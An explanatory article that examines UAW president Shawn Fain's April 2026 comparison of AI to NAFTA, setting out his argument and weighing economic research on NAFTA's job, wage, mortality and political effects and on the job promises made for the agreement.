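# Shawn Fain's comparison of AI to NAFTA, April 2026

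## What Fain said and what his comparison claims

On Thursday 16 April 2026, Shawn Fain, president of the United Auto Workers (UAW), compared the arrival of artificial intelligence (AI) to the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) at a press conference on Capitol Hill, alongside Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and five other labor leaders. NAFTA was in force between the United States, Canada and Mexico from 1994 to 2020 and removed nearly all tariffs (taxes on imports) on goods traded between them. American unions blame it for the loss of millions of factory jobs. Fain argued that American workers had already lived through one upheaval that came with promises of prosperity, and that it had taken their jobs and devastated their towns.

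The UAW has about 400,000 members. Some 150,000 of them work for the Detroit Three, which are General Motors, Ford and Stellantis (the owner of Chrysler and Jeep), according to *Artificial intelligence is the UAW's latest life-threatening crisis* (Haglund, 2026). Other members build farm machinery and heavy trucks. Some work outside factories, including in higher education, health care and casinos (Michigan Public, 2023).

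Fain took office in 2023 and that autumn led the Stand-Up Strike against all three Detroit companies. In October 2026 he won a second four-year term. Feliz Leon (2026) reported in *Shawn Fain's Victory in United Auto Workers Elections Keeps Union on New Course* that Fain had more than two-thirds of the vote against five opponents, with eight of the union's nine regions counted. So he will lead the union when it next bargains with the Detroit Three, whose contracts run out in spring 2028.

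### NAFTA and the workers who remember it

President George H. W. Bush, a Republican, began the NAFTA negotiations, and Bill Clinton, a Democrat, signed the agreement in 1993. Most of Clinton's own party in Congress opposed it. In the UAW's *Trade and the American Dream* (2026), a white paper on NAFTA and its successor, the union counts 59 percent of Democratic legislators voting no, against 24 percent of Republicans. (The paper's summary gives Republicans the majority in that Congress. Democrats held it.)

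The agreement ended some tariffs at once and phased out others over as long as fifteen years. The American tariff on cars was already low, at 2.5 percent, and much of the union's complaint concerns other terms. NAFTA banned the kind of rule that had balanced car making between the United States and Canada since 1965, when a pact between the two countries set production levels and required a certain amount of domestic content. It let investors seek damages from governments whose laws threatened their profits. Labor standards went into a side agreement that the UAW calls toothless. A company could now build a car in Mexico, pay Mexican wages and sell it duty-free to an American buyer, as long as enough of the car's value came from North America. The UAW puts average autoworker pay today at $5.70 an hour in Mexico and $35.30 in the United States, and that gap is central to the union's account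 of NAFTA.

Fain's memory of NAFTA starts before Congress voted on it. In *NAFTA Sucks* (2025), a short UAW video, he recalls watching a 1992 presidential debate as a 22-year-old apprentice electrician in Kokomo, Indiana. Ross Perot, a businessman running as an independent, warned that factories would move south for dollar-an-hour labor with a "giant sucking sound", and Fain decided on the spot to vote for him. The video then lists ten closed plants, including Janesville and Lordstown. The list is effective, but it doesn't show what caused each closure. Janesville stopped making SUVs in the crash of 2008, and Lordstown closed in 2019.

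Workers who kept their jobs also have reason to remember NAFTA, because an employer who credibly threatens to move to Mexico can lead them to ask for less without moving. The UAW writes in its white paper that its members have heard this threat over and over when they asked for more.

Fain added AI to this account recently. In April 2025, he named two "massive transformations" then under way in *President Fain's remarks from April 10 Livestream*, one in the rules of trade and the other in political rights, but did not count AI as one of them.

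### The press conference

Axios reported in *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* that Sanders had gathered the union leaders to press Congress for a moratorium on new AI data centers, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. Sanders argued that it made no sense to "throw millions of people out on the street" with no plan for what came next.

Each of the others spoke for a different workforce. Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, called the race to advance AI without protections for people "reckless and dangerous". Becky Pringle of the National Education Association criticized the first lady, Melania Trump, who had recently appeared with a humanoid robot and suggested that robots like it might one day teach, as Shapero reported for The Hill in *Bernie Sanders, labor leaders warn of AI risks for workers*. Randi Weingarten, president of the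 American Federation of Teachers (AFT), asked why unions should have to fight over such a large change one contract at a time. Sara Nelson of the Association of Flight Attendants refused to take "one step forward" before regulation was in place, according to the AFT's account of the day. Jamie Brown, co-president of National Nurses United, accused hospital executives of using untested AI to push unsafe staffing levels and replace nurses' clinical judgment.

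They agreed that AI is a matter for unions but did not agree on the moratorium. Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026) identifies only the nurses' and flight attendants' leaders as explicit supporters of a slowdown at the event, and Weingarten later told reporters, "We did not call for the moratorium." Fain appeared at the event where the moratorium was discussed, but none of the quotations from him that day endorses it. The headline of Development Docket's *Sanders and UAW's Fain Call for AI Moratorium* (2026), a newsletter summary of a Detroit Free Press story, is therefore hard to accept as it stands.

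The fullest record of Fain's remarks is a Detroit News report that the Miami Herald carried as *Sanders and Fain warn that AI, like NAFTA, could kill American jobs*. Speaking at a lectern with the slogan "AI MUST BENEFIT WORKERS", Fain began with the past, describing "millions of jobs being destroyed on false promises of shared prosperity". He recalled that NAFTA's backers had said it would create millions of jobs and raise living standards everywhere, and had offered retraining in case it did not. He said the result was the Rust Belt, the declining industrial towns around the Great Lakes, and "an angry working class that is ready to burn it all down".

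Then he turned to AI. The "same greedy corporate power brokers" now wanted workers to believe that killing millions of jobs would be good for them. If AI existed only to "finish the job" and wipe out whatever work had survived NAFTA and other bad trade deals, Fain said, "then it's a nonstarter". (Stellantis announced a five-year AI partnership with Microsoft the same day.)

Shapero reported that Fain also vowed in the speech that workers would not become "an adjunct to the tool of AI", a phrase adapted from the UAW's constitution. Axios reported that he demanded a "fair share" of the profits for the working class and mentioned his long campaign for a 32-hour week. According to the AFT, he said the technology can work for the working class or "it will not work at all".

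Sanders said that day that "in 10 years, the idea of a manufacturing job will no longer exist", a line that has since been misattributed to Fain. TechRadar's *'Go to hell'* shows that Sanders was talking about Jeff Bezos's plans to buy factories and automate them, and Development Docket's summary adds the condition that Congress fails to regulate. Haglund reports Fain's warning that car plants could come to run largely without people unless the government steps in, but Fain set no date. An objection to the ten-year timeline therefore doesn't rebut his warning, even if it rebuts Sanders's prediction.

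### The comparison as an argument

Fain was giving a speech and numbered nothing. Put in order, his remarks amount to this:

1. NAFTA destroyed millions of jobs and thousands of communities.
2. Its backers sold it with promises of new jobs, higher living standards and retraining, and did not keep them.
3. AI threatens the jobs that remain.
4. The same interests are now making the same promises, so the result will be the same unless workers gain power over the technology.

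Therefore AI that does not benefit workers is a nonstarter.

Fain's comparison depends heavily on which job losses "millions" counts. In a statement on renegotiating the trade deal, the UAW quoted him on "5 million manufacturing jobs lost since NAFTA". The white paper gives a figure of 4.2 million, but it also attributes the loss of nearly 700,000 American jobs between 1993 and 2010 to the trade deficit with Mexico. The two larger figures cover all factory jobs lost after 1993, whatever the cause, including those lost to the surge of Chinese imports after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Fain is probably using NAFTA as the name of an era, which is also the most charitable reading. He spoke on Capitol Hill of "NAFTA and bad trade deals" together, and his union treats the agreement as the template for later ones. This reading makes his premise easier to defend, but it means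 he is comparing AI to thirty years of trade policy rather than to one agreement.

The job losses would be just as bad if nobody had promised anything, but the broken promises give workers a reason to discount what they hear now. If the people who said "you will get retrained" in 1993 were wrong or insincere, a similar assurance about AI is worth little as evidence. However, a promise broken by one group is little evidence about a promise made by another, unless some common cause broke the first and will break the second. Fain does offer a cause, telling the press conference that a handful of billionaires want all the profits.

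The threat to the remaining jobs depends on what AI does in a car plant. General Motors installed the first industrial robot, Unimate, at a New Jersey parts plant in 1961, as Haglund recounts. A robot of that type repeats a programmed movement and needs every part to arrive in the same place. AI lets a robot interpret what its cameras and sensors pick up and adjust its movements, so in principle it can do work where parts shift, bend or vary. This is usually called physical AI, to distinguish it from AI that handles text and images. Much of the AI already in the industry is less conspicuous. Insiders told FOX 2 Detroit, for *AI in the auto industry*, that car companies had used it for at least a decade in quality inspection, troubleshooting and maintenance. The Miami Herald's *Automakers and workers face existential fight over robots, future* reports that cobots, or collaborative robots,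 which work beside people without a safety fence, are operating at General Motors' Factory Zero in Detroit.

Cheryl Thompson, a consultant who started in the skilled trades at Ford and spent 31 years there, was more hopeful. Thompson told FOX 2 Detroit that new and refitted plants will be full of AI-assisted equipment that somebody has to make work, and that skilled workers should ask how it can bring them better pay, a career ladder and a say in decisions. This is a serious argument for electricians and millwrights, but it offers less to the people who fit door panels. Thompson and Fain could both be right, since a plant could pay its maintenance crew more while employing far fewer people on the line.

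The phrase "finish the job" also implies that AI will harm the same people NAFTA harmed, which is a different claim from saying that the two harm workers in similar ways. AI could harm the same people again even if it bears little resemblance to NAFTA. A town that lost one of its two plants to Mexico has more to fear from robots at the other, however differently machines and imports spread.

"The same interests" is true of some companies but plainly not of others. General Motors led the lobbying for NAFTA in Michigan, according to the UAW, and now has cobots in Detroit. But at the press conference Sanders named Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos and Larry Ellison. When Congress voted on NAFTA, Zuckerberg was nine years old and Bezos had not yet founded Amazon. Sanders nonetheless wrote, in the statement TechRadar quotes, of the "same oligarchs who shipped jobs overseas". The phrase is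 wrong as a claim about these men's histories, but it can still describe their economic position as owners who gain when the wage bill shrinks, which is all Fain's argument requires.

Fain's phrase "the same promises" fits less well. NAFTA's backers promised jobs in 1993, while several of the people selling AI predict job losses. Shapero reports that Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, had warned that as much as half of entry-level white-collar work could vanish. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, had suggested in February 2026 that AI could replace all white-collar work, at every level, in 18 months. These forecasts support Fain's warning about the threat to jobs but weaken his comparison with NAFTA. The carmakers' promises are a closer parallel. They say, in Haglund's summary, that robots will make workers more productive and take over some of the most dangerous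 tasks.

Fain's warning becomes a demand at the word "unless", where he suggests that workers' power could change the outcome. Recent trade history offers a rough test of that idea. In Brookings' *The USMCA and the way forward for trade policy* (2022), the AFL-CIO's president explained that the federation had opposed NAFTA because workers had no real input into it. The federation backed NAFTA's successor among the same three countries, the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA), which unions had helped to shape. It was the first major trade deal the AFL-CIO had supported in almost two decades.

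The UAW, which never endorsed the USMCA, calls the result a paper tiger. Mexico did pass new labor laws, but a carmaker that ignored the rule meant to steer production toward better-paid plants owed a tariff of only 2.5 percent, and many companies paid it. Hersh (2025), in *Did Trump really fix NAFTA?*, written for the Economic Policy Institute, also concluded that the agreement has so far failed North American workers. If both are right, a voice in drafting the rules was not enough, and Fain's own example suggests a need for rules that cost a company more to break than to obey.

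Fain did not say on 16 April what such rules for AI would be. FOX 2 Detroit reported that the labor leaders demanded safeguards and would keep pressing for them, especially in future contracts, but it listed none. Fain repeated the NAFTA comparison at the union's convention in June, again without specific bargaining demands, according to the Miami Herald's *UAW's Shawn Fain warns of AI threat*. The closest thing to a demand in the April coverage is in Development Docket's summary, where Fain wants workers to "have the right to negotiate how AI will impact their jobs".

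## How many jobs NAFTA cost, and where

American factories employed about 16.8 million people in 1993, the year Congress approved NAFTA, and about 12.6 million in 2025. The difference is the UAW's figure of 4.2 million lost jobs, which covers losses from every cause. The union took it from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), whose monthly survey counts everyone on a manufacturing payroll. (One passage of the white paper labels it as durable goods only, which is a slip.)

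The timing makes it hard to attribute the whole loss to NAFTA. BLS counted about 17.3 million factory jobs in 2000, more than before the agreement began, and nearly six million of them disappeared over the next ten years. NAFTA may still have caused some of the loss, since some of its tariff cuts took up to fifteen years and the boom of the late 1990s could have hidden losses in particular towns. Its share therefore has to be estimated separately, and economists have tried to do so in two quite different ways.

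### Turning a trade deficit into jobs

Robert Scott of the Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a Washington think tank with close ties to unions, based his estimate on the trade deficit. Exports support American jobs, while imports replace goods that Americans might have made. Scott converted both into jobs using the number of workers each industry needs per million dollars of output, then subtracted the jobs supported by exports from those displaced by imports.

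Suppose the United States sells Mexico $100 million of car parts, and making each $1 million worth takes 6 workers, including those at suppliers. The exports support 600 jobs. Mexico sells the United States $150 million of finished cars, which would have taken 6.4 workers per $1 million to build in the United States, so the imports displace 960 jobs. The net displacement is 360 jobs.

Scott (2011), in *Heading South*, estimated how many American jobs trade with Mexico supported and displaced across 202 industries. He used an input-output model, which tracks how much each industry buys from the others and how much labor that production requires. In 2010, exports to Mexico worth $131.6 billion supported 791,900 jobs, and imports worth $228.8 billion displaced 1,474,800. The net displacement of 682,900 jobs is the source of the "nearly 700,000" in the UAW's white paper. The United States had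 a small trade surplus with Mexico in 1993, so Scott treated the whole loss as having happened since NAFTA.

About 415,000 of the jobs were in manufacturing. Computers and electronics lost the most (150,300), followed by motor vehicles and parts (108,000). California lost the most jobs of any state, but Michigan lost the largest share of its employment, 1.0 percent, with Indiana next at 0.8 percent. Half of the twenty hardest-hit congressional districts were in Michigan.

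The 682,900 "displaced" jobs include both layoffs and jobs that growing American plants would have added but didn't, so the figure is higher than the number of people laid off. The assumptions behind the subtraction are a bigger problem.

Scott's estimate treats every import from Mexico as replacing an American product. But a television from Mexico may replace one from Malaysia, in which case no American job is lost. Hersh, writing in 2025 for Scott's own institute, EPI, explains that trade policy toward one partner can shift the deficit among countries without changing the overall American balance. If that is right, some of the deficit with Mexico would have arisen with other countries without NAFTA, and those jobs would have been lost anyway.

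The method also assumes that the rest of the economy stays the same. Critics object that interest rates and other national forces set total employment, so workers who lose one job find another. Scott accepted that the Federal Reserve might cut interest rates and make up the loss, and called the estimate an "all else equal" effect. He replied that economists may see no net loss when a hundred factory jobs disappear in Ohio and a hundred construction jobs appear in Las Vegas, but the person in Ohio still loses income, sometimes permanently. This is a fair reply, but it makes the estimate a count of jobs displaced rather than a net loss to the economy. Scott identified only 116,400 of the 682,900 jobs as likely losses to the economy as a whole, because those were lost between 2007 and 2010, when there were few other jobs to go to.

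A crude extrapolation suggests that about a third of the 2010 trade deficit with Mexico would have arisen without NAFTA. By Scott's figures, imports from Mexico grew by 9.0 percent a year from 1980 to 1993 and by 11.7 percent a year afterwards, while export growth rose from 7.7 to 8.3 percent. If the earlier rates had continued, the 2010 deficit would have been roughly $30 billion instead of $97.2 billion.

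Other totals differ mostly because they cover different countries and years. Scott's earlier *The High Price of 'Free' Trade* counted 879,280 jobs lost through 2002 to trade with Mexico and Canada. A United Steelworkers fact sheet (USW 2018) attributes to EPI an estimate of about one million for the two countries together. Most of the losses attributed to Canada later disappeared, as a stronger Canadian dollar nearly closed the deficit in goods other than oil. Nassar (2019), testifying to the House for the UAW, attributed the loss of "hundreds of thousands of manufacturing jobs" to deficits with Mexico. None of these estimates reaches two million, even though they come from people who wanted to show that NAFTA did harm.

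### Comparing places that lost protection

The other approach uses differences in tariff cuts rather than the trade deficit. NAFTA removed large tariffs from some industries and almost nothing from others, so economists can test whether workers in the first group did worse than similar workers in the second. *Looking for Local Labor Market Effects of NAFTA* (Hakobyan and McLaren, 2016) does this for wages, using census data from 1990 and 2000. The working paper version covers 10.3 million workers in 543 areas of similar population.

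They gave each area a vulnerability score:

$$V_c=\frac{\sum_j L_{cj}\,RCA_j\,\tau_j}{\sum_j L_{cj}\,RCA_j}$$

Here $L_{cj}$ is the number of people in area $c$ who worked in industry $j$ in 1990, and $\tau_j$ is the American tariff on that industry's goods from Mexico. $RCA_j$, for revealed comparative advantage, is Mexico's share of world exports of the good divided by its share of world exports of all goods, leaving out trade with the United States. The formula includes $RCA_j$ because even a high tariff doesn't protect workers from Mexican competition if Mexico doesn't make the product.

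A town where 300 people make shoes protected by a 10 percent tariff and 700 make aircraft parts with no tariff would score 3 percent if Mexico were equally good at both. If Mexico instead exports twice its usual share of shoes and half its usual share of aircraft parts, the shoe workers count for more and the score rises to about 6 percent. Actual scores ran from 0.09 to 4.74 percent.

McLaren and Hakobyan found that in places that lost their protection quickly, each point on this scale reduced wage growth over the decade by 1.84 percentage points for people who had not finished high school. Their wages grew about 8 percentage points less in the most vulnerable areas, and 16 points less if they worked in one of the most protected industries. College graduates saw little or no effect.

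A waitress in a South Carolina town that depended on clothing and shoe factories could lose pay too, even though her work doesn't compete with Mexican imports. Laid-off factory workers look for other jobs nearby, and the added competition holds down restaurant wages. This supports Fain's habit of talking about towns as well as plants.

The study measures wages, not jobs, and it ends in 2000, when some tariffs still had years to run. Wages grew faster in areas still waiting for their tariff cuts, possibly because workers had begun to leave and labor was scarce. The local effect also depends on the measure used. When the two economists replaced tariffs with Mexico's share of imports, the damage to whole areas nearly disappeared, while the damage to workers in the competing industries grew. *Local-Labor-Market Effects of NAFTA* (Hakobyan and McLaren, 2018), a preliminary sequel, examined Mexico's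 tariff cuts on American goods, which should have helped American exporters. Hakobyan and McLaren were surprised to find that blue-collar wages grew more slowly in the affected industries and places as well.

In *Local Economic and Political Effects of Trade Deals*, Choi, Kuziemko and colleagues (2024) followed counties year by year before and after 1994, sorting them by how far their 1990 employment depended on industries vulnerable to NAFTA. The exposed counties suffered large and lasting job losses. In a 2022 draft, they report that the losses began in the mid-1990s, well before the surge in Chinese imports, and that government transfer payments offset only a modest part of them.

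The two approaches point to partly different places. Scott's count leans toward Michigan and Indiana, since cars and car parts make up so much of the trade with Mexico. In Hakobyan and McLaren's data the highest scores are in the Carolinas and southern Virginia, where people made carpets, clothing and shoes. Footwear had a 17 percent tariff to lose. The tariff on cars was 2.5 percent, so a measure built from tariffs will hardly register a car plant. (Pickup trucks were an exception, with a 25 percent tariff that NAFTA phased out.)

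The comparison of places is generally the more convincing method, but it probably understates NAFTA's effect on the car industry, where Fain's members work. Tariff measures don't capture the investor protections or the ban on local-production rules that the UAW objects to. Scott found that foreign investment in Mexico rose from 1.0 percent of the country's output before NAFTA to 2.9 percent after it.

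### Why the national effect looks small

Most economists who have estimated NAFTA's effect on the United States as a whole have found a very small one. *Trading Goods for Lives* (Finkelstein, Notowidigdo and Shi, 2026) lists the Congressional Budget Office's 2003 assessment among the studies with small results. It also cites the Congressional Research Service for the usual explanation, that trade with Mexico equaled only about 1.4 percent of American output when the agreement took effect.

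The average American tariff on Mexican goods was already only about 2 percent in 1993. In standard theory, the cost of a tariff to the economy rises with the square of its rate, so a 20 percent tariff does a hundred times the harm of a 2 percent tariff. Abolishing a 2 percent tariff therefore brings the economy almost no gain.

Lorenzo Caliendo and Fernando Parro modeled trade across many industries, including trade in parts for finished goods, and estimated that NAFTA raised American real wages by about 0.11 percent. John Romalis found a net benefit of around zero. *The Economics and Politics of Revoking NAFTA*, by Auer, Bonadio and Levchenko, estimated that ending the agreement would lower American welfare by about 0.2 percent, but that the effect on workers would range from a loss of 2.7 percent in some industries to a gain of 2.26 percent in others.

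That range explains how a town can be ruined even when the average effect is small. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 workers who each earn $40,000, 990 gain $100 a year from cheaper goods, or $99,000 in total, while the other ten lose $8,000 each, or $80,000 in total. The average worker gains $19, or about 0.05 percent. If the ten all worked at one plant in a small town, the diner would lose its customers and the school district would lose tax revenue, but the average wouldn't show these losses.

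Defenders of NAFTA can say that any gain counts and that the winners could have compensated the losers, which is true whether or not anyone did. Models of this type may also fail to detect job losses. As Finkelstein and colleagues point out, the estimate from Caliendo and Parro assumes a perfectly competitive labor market, in which workers don't sit unemployed while they search. A model that rules out unemployment can't be evidence that trade caused none, but it can still show that the trade figures don't conceal a large national gain or loss.

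### Deaths and votes

Finkelstein, Notowidigdo and Shi then studied whether people in exposed places died sooner. They applied Choi and colleagues' exposure measure to death records from 1986 to 2008 in 722 commuting zones, groups of counties that approximate local labor markets. They compared zones in the same part of the country with similar shares of factory work and similar numbers of jobs at risk from automation, which in effect meant comparing factory towns that made different products.

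Before 1994, death rates moved together in zones more and less exposed to NAFTA. They slowly diverged afterwards as tariffs fell and factory jobs disappeared. Finkelstein and colleagues estimate that NAFTA raised the yearly death rate in a zone with average exposure by 0.68 percent (standard error 0.19) over the next fifteen years. This is around six more deaths per 100,000 people each year, on a base of about 880.

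The increase in the death rate was largest among men who were 25 to 44 when NAFTA began. Their death rate rose 8.9 percent more in the most exposed quarter of zones than in the least exposed quarter. Drugs, suicide and alcohol account for only a small part of the extra deaths, since deaths from nearly every major cause rose. About half of the extra deaths were among people over 65, and most of those were women, largely widows. The authors suggest that older people may have lost financial help when their children lost work.

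By their estimates, a trade shock that cuts the local employment rate by one percentage point raises deaths by about 1.5 percent, while a recession that cuts it by the same amount lowers deaths by about 0.5 percent. The difference seems to come from the kind of jobs lost. Trade destroyed mainly factory jobs, and deaths also rose when a recession destroyed factory jobs.

The paper also weighs the deaths against the national gain estimated by Caliendo and Parro. For a 45-year-old man, the 0.11 percent gain becomes a loss worth 0.17 to 0.45 percent of yearly consumption, depending on the value placed on a year of life. The paper rightly calls this calculation highly stylized, because it scales up differences between places into a national total, and a comparison of places can't detect effects that NAFTA had on all of them at once. The finding about exposed places is firmer. It holds after controlling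 for Chinese imports and the opioid epidemic, and *The Silk Road of Ashes* (Noghanibehambari and Fletcher, 2026), an independent study, found that deaths at ages 25 to 55 rose 2.1 percent in high-exposure places relative to low-exposure ones.

Nobody has directly measured the anger of Fain's "angry working class", but exposed counties, which had a history of voting Democratic, turned away from the party in the mid-1990s. Choi and colleagues report in a 2021 version of their paper that by 2000 these counties were voting majority Republican in House elections. Using a survey that interviewed the same people in 1992 and 1994, they also found that those who favored protection from imports moved toward the Republicans while Congress was debating and passing NAFTA.

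Exposure was highest in the Southeast, where Democrats were losing ground for other reasons, which may explain some of the shift there. The survey helps address this concern because voters who favored protection moved away from the Democrats wherever they lived. It also complicates Fain's story, because people who had lost nothing themselves changed sides over NAFTA, so their votes can't simply be a response to a closed plant. The shift was larger among white voters, especially men and those without college degrees, and among social conservatives. Democrats lost these votes even though most of their members of Congress had opposed NAFTA.

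### What happened to the car plants

According to the BLS, makers of motor vehicles and parts employed about 1.2 million people in the United States in 1994 and about 1.3 million in 2000. Employment fell to just under a million in 2007 and to less than 700,000 in 2009. It was back to about a million by 2019 and was roughly the same in 2025.

Employment in the American auto industry grew during NAFTA's first six years, when Americans were buying record numbers of cars and trucks. About a third of the jobs later disappeared in two years during the financial crisis, when General Motors and Chrysler went bankrupt. NAFTA did not cause that collapse, but it may have affected the recovery, because the companies closed American assembly plants in bankruptcy while they and their rivals kept investing in Mexican ones. Scott estimates that growth in Mexico's net exports of vehicles and parts to the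 United States created 30,400 jobs in Mexico in 2010, when the entire American car industry added 25,700.

The UAW also says that the United States lost 17 percent of its assembly plants between 1994 and 2016 and Canada lost 29 percent, while the number in Mexico nearly doubled. According to the white paper, the Detroit Three have closed 65 American plants since 2000, cut their American production by 45 percent and raised their Mexican production by 86 percent.

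Those last two percentages have very different bases, so they don't show a straight transfer. If a company built 80 vehicles in the United States and 10 in Mexico, roughly the Detroit Three's proportions in 2000, a 45 percent cut would remove 36 vehicles from US production and an 86 percent rise would add fewer than nine in Mexico. On these numbers, at most a quarter of the lost production went to Mexico.

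Much of the rest went to competitors such as Toyota, Honda and Hyundai, which took a large part of the American market from Detroit. Several foreign companies built nonunion plants in southern states, including BMW in South Carolina and Mercedes-Benz in Alabama. A job that moves from Flint to Alabama is a loss to Michigan and the UAW but leaves the national total unchanged. This is probably the biggest reason the union has fared so much worse than the industry since 1994.

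Automation's effect on jobs is harder to separate from NAFTA's. Nassar told the House that labor cost per unit of output in vehicle assembly fell from 121.8 to 94.9 on a BLS index between 2000 and 2014. Either fewer workers per car or lower pay would produce such a fall, and his testimony describes both rising productivity and falling wages. Comparisons between areas partly avoid this problem by matching those with similar risks from automation, which a national count of lost factory jobs can't do.

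Stellantis idled its plant in Belvidere, Illinois, which had employed 5,000 people in 2018, and according to the UAW moved the production to Toluca, Mexico, in 2023. The next year, an executive told investors that the company meant to "expand our industrial production into cost competitive countries". Mack Trucks settled a 39-day strike in Pennsylvania in late 2023 and within six months announced a new plant in Mexico. Both decisions came under the USMCA, which kept duty-free trade with Mexico largely in place, so they illustrate the incentive to produce in Mexico more than the effects of NAFTA in the 1990s.

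### Whether "millions" fits NAFTA or trade as a whole

The estimates above suggest that NAFTA alone plausibly cost hundreds of thousands of jobs, and "millions" is wrong if it means the agreement by itself. Scott's method, which probably overcounts, puts the loss from trade with Mexico at about 700,000 jobs. The mortality study offers a rough check. If a one-point fall in the employment rate raises deaths by 1.5 percent, then a 0.68 percent rise in deaths implies that the employment rate fell by about 0.45 points in an average place. Across some 200 million adults, this would be around 900,000 jobs, on the doubtful assumption that the least exposed places neither gained nor lost jobs.

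Fain's claim fits the job losses from trade as a whole. The best-known estimate of US jobs lost to the China shock, by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues in 2016, is 2.0 to 2.4 million between 1999 and 2011. This estimate and Scott's figure use different methods, so they shouldn't simply be added together, but the order of magnitude matches what Fain said about "NAFTA and bad trade deals".

His union has been less careful. The UAW flyer *Tell Washington* (2025) blames NAFTA and the USMCA for shipping "millions of good union jobs" out of the country. Unions represented 19.2 percent of manufacturing workers in 1993, or a little over three million people, and 7.4 percent in 2024, or just under one million. Union factory jobs therefore fell by a little over two million from all causes combined. The flyer's claim is true only if nearly all of those jobs went abroad under the two agreements.

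The UAW's white paper makes a better argument for attributing the larger number of lost jobs to NAFTA, by treating the agreement as a template for later ones. NAFTA's investor protections became part of the 1994 world trade rules, and so of the World Trade Organization. When China joined in 2001, companies could move production there on similar terms. On this view, the China shock is part of NAFTA's legacy. The argument has some merit, since negotiators do copy earlier agreements. But the talks that created the World Trade Organization began in 1986, well before NAFTA, and China's export growth owed much to its own government's decisions. NAFTA may have made the later deals easier to pass without causing the losses that followed them.

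The union's case is stronger when it includes pay as well as jobs. It calculates that real hourly pay in American vehicle manufacturing fell roughly 30 percent between 1993 and 2023 and remains 18 percent below its level before NAFTA, even after the raises that followed the 2023 strike. Mexico contributed to this, but so did non-union competition and lower pay for new hires. Still, none of the job estimates includes the pay workers lost when companies only threatened to move.

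### The socialist reply

In the World Socialist Web Site's *UAW white paper "Trade and the American Dream"* (2026), Jerry White and Tom Hall object that the union's paper blames trade for job losses that capitalism caused. They argue that employers close plants when doing so is profitable, with or without a treaty, and they accuse the union's leaders of helping. They write that thousands of Detroit Three workers have lost their jobs since the 2023 contracts, and that in the weeks when the white paper appeared, the UAW was pushing through an agreement that let International close a truck plant in Springfield, Ohio. They think a campaign for American jobs sets workers in Michigan against workers in Mexico and aligns the union with Donald Trump's trade war.

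Their argument works well against the claim that a job is safe as long as it stays in the country. UAW members lost a great many jobs to the southern plants and the bankruptcies of 2009, neither of which required a trade agreement. The argument is weaker at explaining why some places fared worse than others. The profit motive was as strong in 1990 as in 2000 and operated in every county, so it can't by itself explain why employment and death rates in exposed places diverged from those elsewhere after 1994. Explaining that divergence requires something that changed around then, as the trade rules did.

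Another left critique, *Democratizing North American Trade* from the Political Economy Research Institute in Massachusetts, describes NAFTA as a deal that entrenched corporate rights and made workers in different countries compete in a race to the bottom. The UAW takes a similar position. In its white paper, the union says its fight "isn't with any country" and asks for higher wages in Mexico. White and Hall regard such language as a disguise for nationalism. Their better evidence is the union's demand for a 25 percent tariff on cars that fail its proposed quotas for American production. A Mexican worker whose plant loses orders to Michigan would have good reason to see that tariff as aimed at her.

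## The promises made for NAFTA: new jobs and retraining

Fain told the press conference that NAFTA's backers had promised millions of jobs, but the official promise was much smaller. On 14 September 1993, President Clinton signed the side agreements to NAFTA at the White House and predicted 200,000 American jobs in the first two years and a million in the first five. According to a note printed with Clinton's *Remarks at the Signing Ceremony for the Supplemental Agreements* (1993), the press secretary attributed the million figure to a "staff error" that same day and restated the promise as 200,000 "new export-related jobs" in two years. Critics have continued to use the larger figure. Public Citizen's *NAFTA's Legacy*, for example, says Clinton promised 200,000 jobs a year for five years, which adds up to the withdrawn million.

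The promise covered only "export-related" jobs, so it would still be literally true if exports added 200,000 jobs and imports removed 300,000. *The Failed Case for NAFTA*, by Jeff Faux of EPI, Scott's institute, pointed out that the administration was counting the jobs gained from exports without subtracting those lost to imports. Faux compared this at the time to "confusing gross sales with net profits". The qualifier also tended to be left out. When Clinton signed NAFTA itself that December, he said the agreement would "create 200,000 jobs in this country by 1995 alone" (*Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, 1993).

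Clinton admitted in September that some people would lose their jobs, but added that 18 of 19 serious studies had found no job loss overall. This evidence was weaker than it sounded. *Estimating the Effects of NAFTA* (Arnold, 1993) reviewed 19 studies for the Congressional Budget Office. Among the models that allowed for new investment in Mexico, all but one either assumed that total American employment was fixed or gave no figure for it, so they were not evidence that jobs would be safe.

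### How a trade surplus became 170,000 jobs

The 200,000 figure came from Gary Hufbauer and Jeffrey Schott, economists at the Institute for International Economics in Washington, who had estimated a net gain of about 170,000 jobs. According to Faux, the US Trade Representative's office rounded their estimate up.

Arnold sets out the arithmetic behind an earlier version. Hufbauer and Schott took 31 cases in which developing countries had opened their economies, and assumed that Mexico's exports would grow at the average rate for those countries. They also assumed that foreigners would invest $12 billion a year in Mexico, money that would let Mexico buy more abroad than it sold. By 1995, on these assumptions, Mexico's exports would be $10.3 billion higher and its imports $22.3 billion higher. Three-quarters of that trade would be with the United States, and each $1 billion of improvement in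 the American trade balance would create 14,500 jobs:

$$0.75\times(22.3-10.3)\times 14{,}500\approx 130{,}000$$

The 1993 version forecast that 316,000 jobs would be created and 145,000 lost. It also forecast an American trade surplus with Mexico of $7 billion to $9 billion a year by 1995 and $9 billion to $12 billion a year between 2000 and 2010, in a passage quoted in Citizens Trade Campaign's *Pro-Nafta Forecasts Have Failed Spectacularly* (2011). Much of the predicted gain wasn't due to NAFTA, because the estimate included the effects of reforms that Mexico had already made. Faux wrote that, by the two economists' own figures, only 23,000 of the jobs were still to come from the agreement.

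The United States had a $1.7 billion trade surplus with Mexico in 1993 and a $16.2 billion deficit by 1996, according to IATP's *The Failed Experiment*. American exports to Mexico grew by 36 percent over those three years, but imports grew by 83 percent.

The immediate cause was the fall of the peso. Mexico devalued it in December 1994, and within a few months it had lost about half its value. This made American goods more expensive in Mexico and Mexican goods cheaper in the United States. Foreign investors also pulled their money out, and the inflow that was supposed to pay for the surplus stopped. Faux had warned of this in 1993. Mexican tariffs on American goods averaged about 10 percent, so a 10 percent fall in the peso would cancel the benefit of abolishing them, and Hufbauer himself expected a fall of 10 to 20 percent.

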